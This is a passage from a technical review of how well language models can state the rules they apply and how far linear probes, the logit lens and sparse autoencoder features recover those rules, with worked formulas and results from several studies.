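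On the multiple-choice task, before any training on statements, the fine-tuned GPT-3 scored above 50 percent on six of the ten rule functions. (The paper's introduction says five, but the full results show six.) Its average was about 54 percent, barely better than guessing, but scores ranged from 84 percent for "contains the words W and W′" down to 8 percent for "does not start with the word W". Guessing would almost never produce a score as low as 8 percent, so the model must have systematically preferred the wrong statement for that rule. Sherburn and colleagues warn that a model may choose whichever option most resembles the strings in the prompt, which could easily lead it to the wrong statement when the rule contains "not".

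Teaching the model to recognise a correct statement of the rule was much easier than teaching it to write one. Training on multiple-choice problems raised its average score to about 79 percent. Sherburn and colleagues held out two rule functions at a time, so that the model couldn't find the answer by eliminating the rules it had seen in training. It scored above 90 percent on four of the ten rule functions and above 50 percent on nine.

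The written statements may have been so poor partly because training on one-word labels damaged the model's ability to answer in sentences. This can't be the whole explanation, because the later training on statements should have repaired much of that damage. Another possible reason is that the statement training was narrow, with only nine rule functions at a time. Sherburn and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, that fine-tuning may have added something like a linear classifier at the end of the network, which turns the final activations into a label. The parts of the model that produce sentences would then have no access to the rule. Testing this would require interventions on the model's internals.

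### Reporting preferences that only the training contained

In all the experiments described so far, the model could read labelled examples while it wrote its statement. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) removed the examples and had the model report numbers instead of a statement graded pass or fail, so that a partly correct report could receive partial credit.

They trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters. Each character made one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, always chose between two condos that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. For each character, Plunkett and colleagues drew five random weights between −100 and 100, one per attribute. If w₁ to w₅ are the weights and a₁ to a₅ are the attributes of an option, each put on a common scale, then

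value of the option = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄ + w₅a₅

and the character takes the option with the higher value. The training data contained 50 choices for each character but never the weights. Because the weights were random, Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones, and common sense about condos was no help.

After training, each model made 50 new choices for each character. Plunkett and colleagues used logistic regression to find the attribute weights that best accounted for these two-way choices. These weights estimate the rule the model had learned to apply. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model to consider a choice and report only how heavily it weighted each attribute. They averaged ten reports per character and compared the averages with the estimated weights.

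The table gives the correlations, where 1 would be perfect agreement in a straight-line relation and 0 would be none.

| Comparison | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Planted weights with learned weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Reports of the original, untrained model with learned weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reports after training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reports after further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

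The second row is the control, for which Plunkett and colleagues asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini the same questions before training them on choices. Those models could draw on everything they had already learned about people and condos, but their reports had almost no relation to the learned weights. The 0.54 and 0.50 must therefore come from what the models learned in the training on choices.

For the last row, Plunkett and colleagues trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves and averaged the results. They used the planted weights as the correct answers, even though the learned weights would have been slightly more accurate. The learned weights differ from the planted ones partly because the models kept some of their common-sense preferences, and the researchers didn't want the models to improve just by learning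 to report those preferences.

The correlation between a character's learned and reported weights can be roughly converted into a held-out accuracy. Each set of weights is a vector in five dimensions, as is the difference between two options. If that difference is equally likely to point in any direction, the learned and reported weights favour the same option in a share 1 − θ/180 of all choices, where θ is the angle in degrees between the two weight vectors. The correlation is roughly the cosine of θ because the planted weights average about zero.

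For GPT-4o, a correlation of 0.54 gives an angle of about 57 degrees and agreement on 68 percent of choices. After training on reports, agreement rises to about 77 percent. By comparison, guessing would give 50 percent, the untrained model's reports 53 percent, and the planted weights themselves only 82 percent. By this estimate, the reports are far from complete but useful for prediction, and after training they predict choices nearly as well as the planted weights do. The true figures may be somewhat higher, since 50 choices give only an imprecise estimate of the learned weights.

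Plunkett and colleagues also tested preferences that they had not planted. They had the models choose for 100 new characters, such as Jean Valjean shopping for cereal, and estimated the weights from 100 choices for each character. The same training on reports raised the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini, which suggests that the training taught more than a list of planted numbers. This is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, however, because these preferences were not assigned at random. A model could guess which cereal attributes Jean Valjean would care about without using any knowledge of its own choices, and another model might guess equally well. Distinguishing self-knowledge from such guessing requires a test of privileged access, which compares one model with another.

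Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspect, even about the planted weights. Training a model to choose high ceilings for Macbeth may also train it to say that Macbeth cares about high ceilings. The report would then match the choice without the model having examined how it chooses. An investigator who only wants to predict choices can use the reports whether or not the model introspects. But if the match is a side effect of this kind of training, she has less reason to expect it for behaviour that the model learned in another way.

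Several differences could explain the large contrast with GPT-3's zero percent. GPT-4o is a much later model and had already learned to answer questions. It had to give five weights for named attributes, whereas GPT-3 had to find the form of the rule as well as its content. The scoring also differed. GPT-4o's reports were scored by correlation, so a report with the right sign on four of five weights still contributes, while a GPT-3 answer that states "ends with 'sharp'" as "contains 'sharp' and a noun" gets no credit. No experiment has yet varied these differences one at a time with the same model.

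### Success without a rule to state

A model that succeeds at a task but can't state the rule may be applying a rule it can't put into words, or it may be succeeding without such a rule. Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on this with HERO'S JOURNEY, a text-adventure benchmark. They tested several more recent models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash. Both are smaller members of their families, so the results don't describe the strongest models of 2026.

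The model reads accounts of earlier adventures and then has to defeat a new guardian by going to a shop, buying a weapon, travelling to the guardian and fighting it. The right weapon depends on the guardian's class and role by a rule that the accounts never state. There are four attribute tasks, each with a different form of rule:

- In the additive task, class and role each contribute a number, and the sum is the size of the weapon.
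- In the compositional task, the class determines the weapon's size and the role its colour.
- In the conditional task, the class determines whether the role controls size or colour.
- In the override task, the class determines the size, except that one special role always requires the same weapon.

Four procedural tasks use the same forms for rules about actions, such as whether to perform a ritual before or after buying a weapon. The accounts always contain enough information to identify the rule, and they also include four irrelevant stories.

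Zheng and colleagues asked each model to describe the rule and had another language model, Qwen3.5-27B, grade the description. Its grades agreed with those of two human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other. The statement score runs from 0 for a wrong rule to 1 for a correct one. The task score rewards quick success:

task score = success rate × (n/t − 1) ÷ (n − 1)

Here n is the number of options a player would have to try to be certain of success, and t is the attempt on which the model succeeds. Success on the first attempt gives 1, and success on the last possible attempt gives 0.

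Several models had reasonable task scores but statement scores at or near zero. To judge whether this shows unstated knowledge, we need to know what a player without any rule would score. A player who tries the options in random order scores zero only when the right option comes last, so trial and error scores above zero on average, although Zheng and colleagues treat it as worth zero. The second column below gives this average, calculated by applying the formula to every position of the right option. The other columns give the task score followed by the statement score.

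| Attribute task | Random order | Gemini-3.1-Flash | GPT-5.4-mini | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.32 | 0.49 / 0.47 | 0.65 / 0.47 | 0.63 / 0.71 |
| Compositional | 0.23 | 0.45 / 0.47 | 0.93 / 0.60 | 0.75 / 0.79 |
| Conditional | 0.29 | 0.29 / 0.00 | 0.35 / 0.00 | 0.57 / 0.64 |
| Override | 0.36 | 0.60 / 0.00 | 0.83 / 0.42 | 0.78 / 1.00 |

On the conditional task, both models did about as well as random trial and error would, so there is little success to explain. The same is true of the additive procedural task, where random order gives 0.42. Qwen3.5-27B scored 0.41 there and Meta's Llama-4 scored 0.42, both with statement scores of zero. (The comparison relies on the formula. A worked example in the paper gives 0.42 for success on the third of five attempts, where the formula gives 0.17.)

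Gemini's result on the override task is different, since 0.60 is well above trial and error and its statement score is zero. But a model can solve this task by finding the most similar earlier guardian and copying the weapon from that account. If the new guardian has the special role, it needs the same weapon as every earlier guardian with that role. Otherwise, it needs the same weapon as an earlier guardian of its class. The model can therefore answer correctly without combining the two observations into a rule.

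Zheng and colleagues also suspect copying, and they tested for it by changing how many informative accounts the model saw. If a model infers the rule, its score should rise until the accounts are enough to identify the rule, then level off. They saw this pattern in four of the eight tasks, including the compositional and override attribute tasks. On the conditional task, the score peaked while the accounts were still incomplete and then fell. The score followed the chance of picking the right weapon at random from those already mentioned, which is high when only a few weapons appear in the accounts and the right one is among them.

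Where models seemed to infer rules, doing well at a task tended to go with stating its rule correctly. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.54 across all six models and eight tasks, 0.72 on the attribute tasks, and 0.85 for the seven people who took part. People who missed the rule generally did badly at the task too, as one would expect if they could succeed only by finding it. The human sample is small, and each person attempted only one version of each task.

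The statement scores may also understate what the models could do. Zheng and colleagues limited replies to 512 tokens, which leaves little room for written reasoning. Some task scores rose when models had to write down a rule and improve it. For example, Qwen3.5-27B went from 0.42 to 0.87 on the compositional attribute task with a method that repeatedly checks a candidate rule against counterexamples. In Loo and colleagues' experiment, however, asking for a rule lowered GPT-4's accuracy. A likely reason for the difference is that GPT-4 wrote its rule once and then gave the labels, with no separate step for finding and correcting mistakes.

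Failure at the task doesn't prove that a model has missed the rule, either. On the compositional procedural task, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B had a statement score of 0.42 but a task score of 0.03. It often identified at least part of the rule, yet almost never carried out the right sequence of actions efficiently. When Zheng and colleagues let GPT-5.4-mini name the right procedure in a single answer, its accuracy on the procedural tasks was 27 percentage points higher than its task score.

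## What linear probes recover, and when the model does not act on it

A model's statement of its rule is often wrong or incomplete, so an investigator with access to the activations can try to read the rule from them instead. The simplest tool for this is a linear probe. It can show that a weighted sum of the activations recovers some piece of information, but the model may not use that information when it chooses a label.

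### Fitting a probe

Suppose the investigator wants to know whether the activations distinguish strings that contain "lizard" from strings that don't. She takes five steps:

1. She runs the model on several hundred strings, half of them with the word, and records the residual stream at one layer and one position, usually the last token before the label. This gives her one vector h for each string.
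2. She marks each vector with the answer that she wants from the probe: y = 1 if the string contains "lizard" and y = 0 if it doesn't.
3. On some of the strings, she fits a logistic regression:

   P(y = 1 | h) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here w has one weight for each number in h, w·h is the weighted sum, and b is a constant. Fitting means choosing w and b to make the known answers as probable as possible. If w·h + b is 2, the probability is 88 percent.
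4. She repeats this at other layers and picks the layer where the probe does best on a second set of strings.
5. She reports the accuracy on a third set, which she hasn't used to fit the probe or pick the layer.

With more than two possible answers, each answer k has its own weights w_k and constant b_k. Its probability is e^(w_k·h + b_k) divided by the sum of the same expression over all the answers, so the probabilities add up to 1.

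The separate sets are necessary because a probe with 4,096 weights can split 200 vectors into almost any two groups, including random ones, so its accuracy on the strings used for fitting is not evidence that the vectors encode the rule. Picking the best of several dozen layers by their accuracy on the test strings would also inflate the reported accuracy. *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) used one third of 600 trials to fit the probe, one third to pick the layer and one third to test. In 10 of the 16 models, the best layer changed when the experiment was repeated with new random trials.

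### Three targets

A probe trained to predict the model's output label should work well in the late layers, since the model computes its answer from those activations. But it works equally well whatever the rule is.

She can also train the probe on a property of the input, such as whether it contains "lizard". High accuracy then shows that the model represents the word's presence, but a model that applies the rule "ends with a digit" may represent it too. If the model does apply "contains 'lizard'", the property matches the model's label on every string that it labels correctly, so she can't tell which of the two the probe detects unless she includes strings that the model gets wrong.

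Only a probe for the rule's identity gives direct evidence of which rule is in force. To train one, a researcher writes many prompts, half with examples labelled by the rule "contains 'lizard'" and half with examples labelled by the rule "starts with 'lizard'". She adds a new string to each prompt, records the activation at the end of the string, and trains the probe to tell which rule the examples followed. If both rules give the new string the same label, the probe can't distinguish the rules from that label alone.

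This method needs a list of candidate rules and labelled examples of each, so it can only identify rules that the investigator has already thought of. If the model actually applies "has 'lizard' in an odd position", a probe trained on the other two rules will still return one of them. The investigator also takes the training labels from the planted rules, so when the model has learned some other rule from the examples, she trains the probe to give the wrong answer.

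Fine-tuning makes a rule probe harder to build. A fine-tuned model has the same planted rule on every input, so its activations give the probe no different rules to distinguish. The investigator would need several models, each fine-tuned on a different rule, and a probe fitted on one may not work on another. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, fitted a probe for facts stated in the prompt and left it unchanged while the model was trained further on programming. Its accuracy fell from 86.4 to 71.4 percent, while a probe refitted at each stage still reached 79.2 percent.

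### Control tasks

A probe may score well because it has learned the task from its own training data, even if the model's activations contribute little. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to predict a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a 2018 language model. For the control task, they randomly gave each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. A probe can predict these tags only by memorising each word's tag. They define *selectivity* as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

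| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, first layer of ELMo | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, first layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The neural network probe is barely more accurate than the linear probe on the real task, but it can memorise almost any assignment of tags, so its 97.3 percent accuracy is weaker evidence about what ELMo represents.

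*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that accuracy on a control task depends only on the probe. The paper's probing method scored 74.5 percent on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it would be the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Hewitt and Liang's figures support the objection. The same kind of linear probe scored 6 points higher on the control task with ELMo's first layer than with its second, and they suggest this is because word identity is easier to read from the first layer. Low selectivity therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks the property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, concludes only that when selectivity is low, one can't tell whether the probe used the relevant structure.

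A control task is only useful if it preserves the shortcut that the probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether transplanting an activation from a model's written reasoning leads to a correct answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting the position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, with an average AUROC advantage of 0.26 to 0.28 in the two models tested. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one. For a rule probe, the investigator could shuffle the rule labels among prompts that end with the same new string.

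She should also check how much she could predict from the text alone. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, trained a probe to predict whether a model's mathematical reasoning would end in the right answer. It reached an AUROC of 0.81 for both models they tested, but a classifier using eleven simple features of the written reasoning reached 0.77 and 0.78. Their results also depended on how they trained the probe. They compared two kinds of failed reasoning using two probes with the same activations but different training labels and settings. One probe tended to score the first kind higher (AUROC 0.76), and the other tended to score it lower (0.40).

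### The logit lens

The logit lens reads activations without any training. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020. It applies the model's own final step to the residual stream at an earlier layer ℓ:

logits at layer ℓ = LayerNorm(h_ℓ) × W_U + b_U

LayerNorm rescales the vector, and W_U and b_U are the weights and constants the model normally uses to turn its last activation into one logit per token. In the lizard task, the investigator could calculate z(T) − z(F) after every layer to see where the model's preference for "True" develops.

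Since the lens has no weights to fit, it can't memorise anything. But it shows only which tokens an activation makes more likely, and a rule such as "contains 'lizard'" isn't a token. It also misses information in an early layer that only later layers convert into a prediction. The tuned lens, a variant, is meant to compensate for this with a small learned correction at each layer.

### Probes on known rules

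In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a linear probe could recognise the same rules in words it had never seen. They built short sequences from patterns such as AABB and ABBA, using two vocabularies with no words in common. For example, "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil" both follow ABBA. They trained the probe to identify the pattern in one vocabulary and tested it in the other. They gave it only the vector that a layer adds to the residual stream, not the whole stream. The probe transferred best in the middle layers, where a similar probe for the visible word itself did worse.

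A probe that had memorised words would have failed this test. The investigator in the lizard case could run a similar test by training a probe to distinguish "contains 'lizard'" from "starts with 'lizard'" and then trying it on the same two rules for "broke". But a pattern like ABBA is visible in the input sequence, so Zhang and colleagues' probe detects an abstract property of the input and doesn't show that the model applies a rule. They also found that removing certain middle-layer components damaged the model's reasoning more than removing others. But they chose these components by a different criterion, so the result doesn't show that the model used the information their probe found.

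Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, gave models a set of examples in which one contradicted the rest. In one task, the model has to infer an arithmetic operation from the examples and apply it to new numbers. If the operation is addition, 3 and 4 give 7, but the corrupted example follows another operation, so 3 and 4 might give 12. Across two tasks and four models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, corrupting one example lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average and by up to 58. When this turned a right answer into a wrong one in the arithmetic task, the new answer followed the corrupted example's operation in 81 percent of cases for Qwen3-4B and 71 percent for Llama-3.2-3B.

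Jiao and colleagues trained linear probes for each possible operation at every layer. When all the examples agreed, the probes gave high confidence to the correct operation and low confidence to the others. When one example was corrupted, confidence in the corrupted operation rose well above that low level, and the correct operation remained detectable. Both operations were clearest in the early and middle layers. From these probes alone, an investigator would know that the model had two candidate rules, but not which one would determine its answer.

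For the logit lens, they changed the prompt to ask for the operation itself, so the model could name the rule in its next token. In the last layer they show, the correct operation had a probability of 0.53 without corruption. With one corrupted example, the correct operation had 0.39 and the corrupted operation had 0.22. These figures are for the rule the model was about to state, which may not be the rule it applies when the prompt asks for a number.

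In Chen, Liu and colleagues' (2026) *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-Task Recurrence*, the rules generate sequences of numbers. Each number depends on the previous two:

next number = a₁ × last number + a₂ × the one before (mod 127)

Chen and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on number sequences from two rules without marking which rule produced which sequence. Each rule computes the next number as a₁ times the last number plus a₂ times the one before it, mod 127 (the remainder after division by 127). The sequence 1, 2 continues with 3 if a₁ = a₂ = 1, and with 7 if a₁ = 2 and a₂ = 3. Probes for the identity of the rule did little better than chance in one-layer models and in the first layer of two-layer models, but they identified the rule well in the second layer.

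A rule probe may identify the planted rule even when the model computes its answers another way. Chen and colleagues trained models on sequences in which each number is the sum of the previous three. From the fifth number on, doubling the previous number and subtracting the one four places back gives the same result, and models readily learned this shortcut. A probe trained to distinguish the three-number rule from other planted rules could succeed whichever formula the model uses. The model's prediction of the fourth number can show which one it uses, because the shortcut needs four earlier numbers and only three are available.

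### Right in the activations, wrong in the answer

Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari studied cases in which a model gives a wrong answer while a probe finds the right one. In each prompt, they paired eight nouns with eight action words, such as "door: paint", then inserted 64 random tokens and asked for the action paired with one of the nouns. They drew new pairs every time, so the answer couldn't come from the models' original training.

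Ravulapalli and colleagues tested 16 models with 410 million to 14 billion weights and examined the 14 that made enough mistakes. When a model answered wrongly, the probe found the correct action 32 percent of the time on average, compared with 12.5 percent for picking one of the eight actions at random. The rate ranged from around chance for the weakest models to 65 percent for OPT-1.3B. They also kept the list of pairs fixed and asked about each noun in turn, to rule out that the probe only detected which actions were in the prompt or which came last. The probe's answer tended to change with the question in 15 of the 16 models.

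Such a probe could mislead an investigator who wants to predict the model's answers. On these trials, a probe that identifies the correct action gives the wrong prediction of the model's output. In the lizard case, a probe may detect "lizard" in a string that the model labels False. The probe then supports the planted rule but mispredicts the model's label. Disagreement between the probe and the model is still informative, because it often means the model has made a mistake. A score based on this disagreement separated right from wrong answers better than the model's confidence did, with an AUROC 0.079 higher.

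Some decodable information has no effect on behaviour. According to *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), earlier researchers removed certain features that probes had found and saw no change in what the model did. In *Legible Failures*, however, Ravulapalli and colleagues added to the residual stream a vector pointing from the model's answer towards the probe's, and accuracy rose in all eight models they tested, by 16.8 points on average. The later layers can therefore respond to this information, although the experiment doesn't show that they normally use it.

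The information may even reach the logits without changing the answer. Ravulapalli and Chadha give a counterexample that fits the lizard task. Suppose z(F) is always 0, and z(T) is −1 if the string contains "lizard" and −2 if it doesn't. The model then always answers False. A probe on its last activation can detect "lizard" in every string the model gets wrong, but the same information is present in z(T). The probe's success therefore doesn't show that the model loses the information before the output.

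They tested this possibility on Pythia-1.4B by training one decoder on the last activation and another on the logits. On 193 of the fully trained model's mistakes, the decoders found the right action 14.0 and 18.1 percent of the time, with no detectable difference in how well they predicted it overall. Both figures are close to the 16.7 percent expected from picking one of the prompt's six actions at random. A probe in a separate experiment on the same model found the right action in 95.3 percent of failures. The two-decoder test was harder because the prompts were worded differently in training and testing, and there were only 20 training examples for each action. It also used the last layer instead of one chosen for the probe. Because the results differ so much, it is risky to treat any single probe's accuracy as a measure of how much information a model contains.

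### Rules that work but can't be read

Chen and colleagues' one-layer models applied rules that a linear probe couldn't identify, so a failed probe doesn't show that a rule is absent. To check that the models followed the rules, they gave them sequences that began with random numbers and ended with a few generated by one of the two rules. Five trained models, with one or two layers, continued with the correct number at least 98 percent of the time for each rule. The one-layer models must distinguish the rules somehow, perhaps in a form that isn't linear or at a place the probes didn't cover, but Chen and colleagues leave the mechanism as an open question.

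In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) looked for the same mismatch in larger models using function vectors. For a task such as naming a country's capital, he averaged the activations from 15 prompts with worked examples and subtracted the average from 15 prompts without any. Adding a multiple of the resulting vector to the residual stream can make a model perform the task without examples. Nadaf tested 12 tasks on each of six models, for 72 combinations. He counted steering as successful if accuracy exceeded 10 percent, and answers as readable if, at some layer, the logit lens placed their first token among the top ten in more than 10 percent of cases.

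In ten combinations, steering worked but the logit lens did not recover the answer. The reverse happened in only three. The largest gap for capitals was in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, where steering reached 88.0 percent and the lens 5.6 percent. Nadaf then trained a small neural network as a more powerful probe, with a control version trained on shuffled answers. The probe recovered the answer in five of the ten combinations, including capitals in the base Llama model. None of his decoders recovered it in the other five.

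Three of these five combinations are weak evidence because they involve the colours of objects, a task with so few possible answers that the control probe put the right one in its top ten 88 to 99 percent of the time. The real probe had to beat the control by 5 points, which was difficult or impossible, so the test can't show whether the activations contain the answer. Without the control, however, the real probe's 82 to 88 percent would have been mistaken for success in all six models.

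Nadaf's decoders also worked on activations from runs without the function vector, in which the model may not have been computing the answer. Applying the logit lens to steered runs raised its score from 1 to 92 percent for one of the five combinations, object colours in the instruction-tuned Mistral model. For the tasks the lens had missed in the Llama and Gemma models, it still showed almost nothing, although steering worked.

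Part of that remaining gap may come from the scoring. Nadaf counted a steered answer as correct if the right text appeared anywhere in the first few generated tokens, but scored the lens only on the next token. By the looser standard, a reply that only repeats a word would count as giving its first letter, and "first letter" in base Llama is another of the five combinations. Neither objection about the tasks applies to the one remaining combination, synonyms in the instruction-tuned Mistral model. Nadaf's results show that steering can work where a decoder fails on unsteered activations, but they don't establish that a model can apply a rule that can't be decoded from its activations.

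### Probes and statements on the same rules

No study appears to have scored both a trained probe and the model's own statement on the same planted rules, though each would be a natural check on the other. *Don't Ask* (2026), which examines language models' numerical self-reports, points out that a probe's accuracy doesn't show that the model uses what the probe detects. It considers self-reports as a possible source of independent evidence.

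The closest comparison is in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which concerns artificial changes to a model's activations instead of classification rules. A linear probe detects whether a change has taken place, and the model has to report it in words. The paper then calculates an extraction ratio:

extraction ratio = margin of the model's reports ÷ margin of the probe

If the margin is the accuracy above guessing, a probe that distinguishes two rules 90 percent of the time has a margin of 40 points. A model that picks the right rule 70 percent of the time has a margin of 20 points, so the ratio of the model's margin to the probe's is 0.5. A ratio near zero would suggest that the activations contain information that the model can't state. If the probe's margin is near zero, the ratio is uninformative, and the paper excludes such cases from its main analysis.

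To use this ratio for planted rules, an experimenter would have to give the model the same list of candidate rules as the probe, since writing a rule from scratch is much harder than choosing between two. The experimenter would also need inputs on which the probe's rule and the stated rule give different labels, to test which better predicts the model's labels.

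## What sparse autoencoder features recover

A linear probe can only find a rule that the investigator has already thought of. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its features without labels, so it gives her a long list of candidates, and she can look for those that are active when the model answers True.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Most numbers in an activation are hard to interpret because they respond to several unrelated concepts. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position* that sparse autoencoders are based on the idea that a large body of text involves a vast number of concepts, but any one piece involves only a few.

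Let h be an activation with d numbers, and let m be the number of dictionary features, which is usually much larger than d. The encoder turns h into a code f with one number per feature, and the decoder turns the code back into an approximation ĥ:

f = ReLU(W_enc × h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec × f + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and f_i is the strength with which feature i is active. Training adjusts the weights W and constants b to minimise, over a very large number of activations,

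loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (|f₁| + |f₂| + … + |f_m|)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalizes active features, so most of the code is zero, and a larger λ makes the code sparser. A common variant, the TopK SAE, drops the second term and keeps only the K largest numbers in each code. Researchers describe an SAE by its width, m, and its L0, the average number of features active at once. Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models, includes widths from about 16,000 to a million.

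### From features to a candidate rule

In the lizard task, the investigator runs the model on several hundred strings and records its label for each one, together with the code at every token. A "lizard" feature would be active at the word itself and perhaps nowhere else, so she takes each feature's highest value in the string. She can then rank the features by their association with the label:

score of feature i = |average f_i over True strings − average f_i over False strings|

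Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) select features with this formula in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, but they use each dataset's correct labels. An investigator who wants to recover the rule the model applied should use the labels the model gave.

Alternatively, she can rank features by their effect. She sets f_i to zero, lets the model finish its computation, and measures the change in z(T) − z(F). If she simply replaced h with the SAE's reconstruction, she would also remove whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a critical survey of 138 studies, therefore describe an edit that keeps this remainder:

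new h = h + W_dec × (f′ − f)

Here f′ is the code after the change. The new activation differs from the old one only by the feature she removed.

She then reads the labels of the highest-ranked features and writes a rule. If the top feature has the label "lizard", both "contains 'lizard'" and "starts with 'lizard'" are candidates, because the feature's highest value in a string doesn't depend on the word's position. The False strings can help her choose between them, because a model that applies "starts with 'lizard'" will answer False to many strings in which the feature is active.

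Recovering the rule from sparse autoencoder features can fail in several ways. The dictionary may have no feature for the concept, or it may have several that each cover part of it. A narrower feature may activate in place of a broader one on some inputs, and a feature's label may be inaccurate.

### First letters as a test with a known answer

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied these problems on a task with easily checked answers. They prompted Gemma-2-2B with examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and asked for the first letter of a new word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on the activation at the word and found the SAE feature most closely aligned with the probe. None of the Gemma Scope SAEs had features that identified first letters as well as the probes did.

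Some concepts were split between features. One SAE had one feature for words starting with "l" and another for words starting with "L". This does little harm if an investigator looks at both features, since she can combine them. But if she tests only lower-case strings, she would see only one feature and might not realise that the rule also covers capitals.

A less visible problem is what Chanin and colleagues call *feature absorption*. One feature in the third layer seemed to detect words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, calculated over words instead of fields. But it did not activate on "short". A feature for the word "short" activated instead, and its direction included a "starts with S" component about a fifth as large as the main feature's. The "short" feature was about five times as active, so it contributed roughly the same amount.

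To check that the model relied on the "starts with S" component of the "short" feature, Chanin and colleagues removed the whole feature, which reduced the model's preference for the letter S far more than removing any other feature did. Removing everything in the feature except that component had no significant effect.

Training produces absorption because one combined feature adds less to the loss than two separate ones. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and t the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. At the word "short", the activation contains s + t. Two separate features, each with strength 1, add 2λ to the loss. A single feature along s + t needs strength √2, so it adds only about 1.41λ and reconstructs the activation equally well. The "starts with S" feature must then be inactive on "short", or the reconstruction would contain s twice.

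The saving depends on "short" always starting with S. If t sometimes occurred without s, the merged feature would add an s that wasn't there. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data made from four known directions. When the four occurred independently, an SAE recovered all of them. When the second occurred only together with the first, the SAE merged the first into the feature for the second, and the feature for the first no longer fired when both were present.

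"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every language-model SAE tested, including hundreds from public collections. It was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. The paper's measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases where the main features are all inactive and one other feature has a much larger effect than the rest.

Sparse autoencoder features can suggest a narrower rule than the planted one. Suppose the planted rule is "contains a word starting with S". If the investigator ranks features by their effect on a string containing "short", the top feature is labeled "short", and she may conclude that the model looks for that word. The same could happen with "mentions a reptile". If narrower features have absorbed much of the "reptiles" feature, her list may contain only "lizard", "snake" and "turtle", and a rule that names only these three fails on "iguana".

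Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more optimistic in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They prove that if activations are sparse sums of fixed directions, larger SAEs with suitable sparsity recover more of those directions, starting with the most common. A broad feature that disappears as the dictionary grows should return once the dictionary is large enough to hold both the broad and the narrow features. They trained SAEs with widths from 512 to 131,072, and about 70 percent of the features at a width of about 4,000 had a match in every larger SAE. For three hierarchies (word prefixes, places and species), recovery at every level was best at one of the two largest widths.

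This doesn't yet refute the finding by Chanin and colleagues of more absorption at 65,000 features than at 16,000. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg used two models that turn texts into vectors for tasks such as search, while Chanin and colleagues studied models that generate text. The results also depend on choosing the right sparsity, which nobody knows in advance for a real model.

### When the label is wrong

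An SAE has far too many features for people to label by hand, so researchers have a language model do it. They usually show it texts on which a feature is strongly active and texts on which it isn't, and ask what the first group has in common. Another model can then test the description by predicting where the feature will be active. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adapted this test to images. Their describing model was given five examples with high activity, and their predicting model was given five others plus five random ones. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity. This score didn't correlate with other common measures of SAE quality, such as reconstruction error and sparsity, so a good result on those measures doesn't guarantee accurate labels, at least for images.

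This test is easy when the examples are random. Suppose a feature is active only on "lizard" but is labeled "reptiles". The predicting model will correctly assign high activity to strings with "lizard" and none to random strings, which rarely mention any reptile. Only a string with "snake" or "turtle" would expose the error. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore regard a label as well supported only if it also predicts activity correctly on such near misses and distinguishes the feature from similar ones.

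Kantamneni and colleagues found several misleading labels when they looked for the single most predictive feature for each dataset. For places in Italy, the best feature had an AUROC of 0.989, but its label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". For male historical figures, the best feature was labelled "references to female individuals", which was useful only to someone who noticed that the feature was active on the negative examples.

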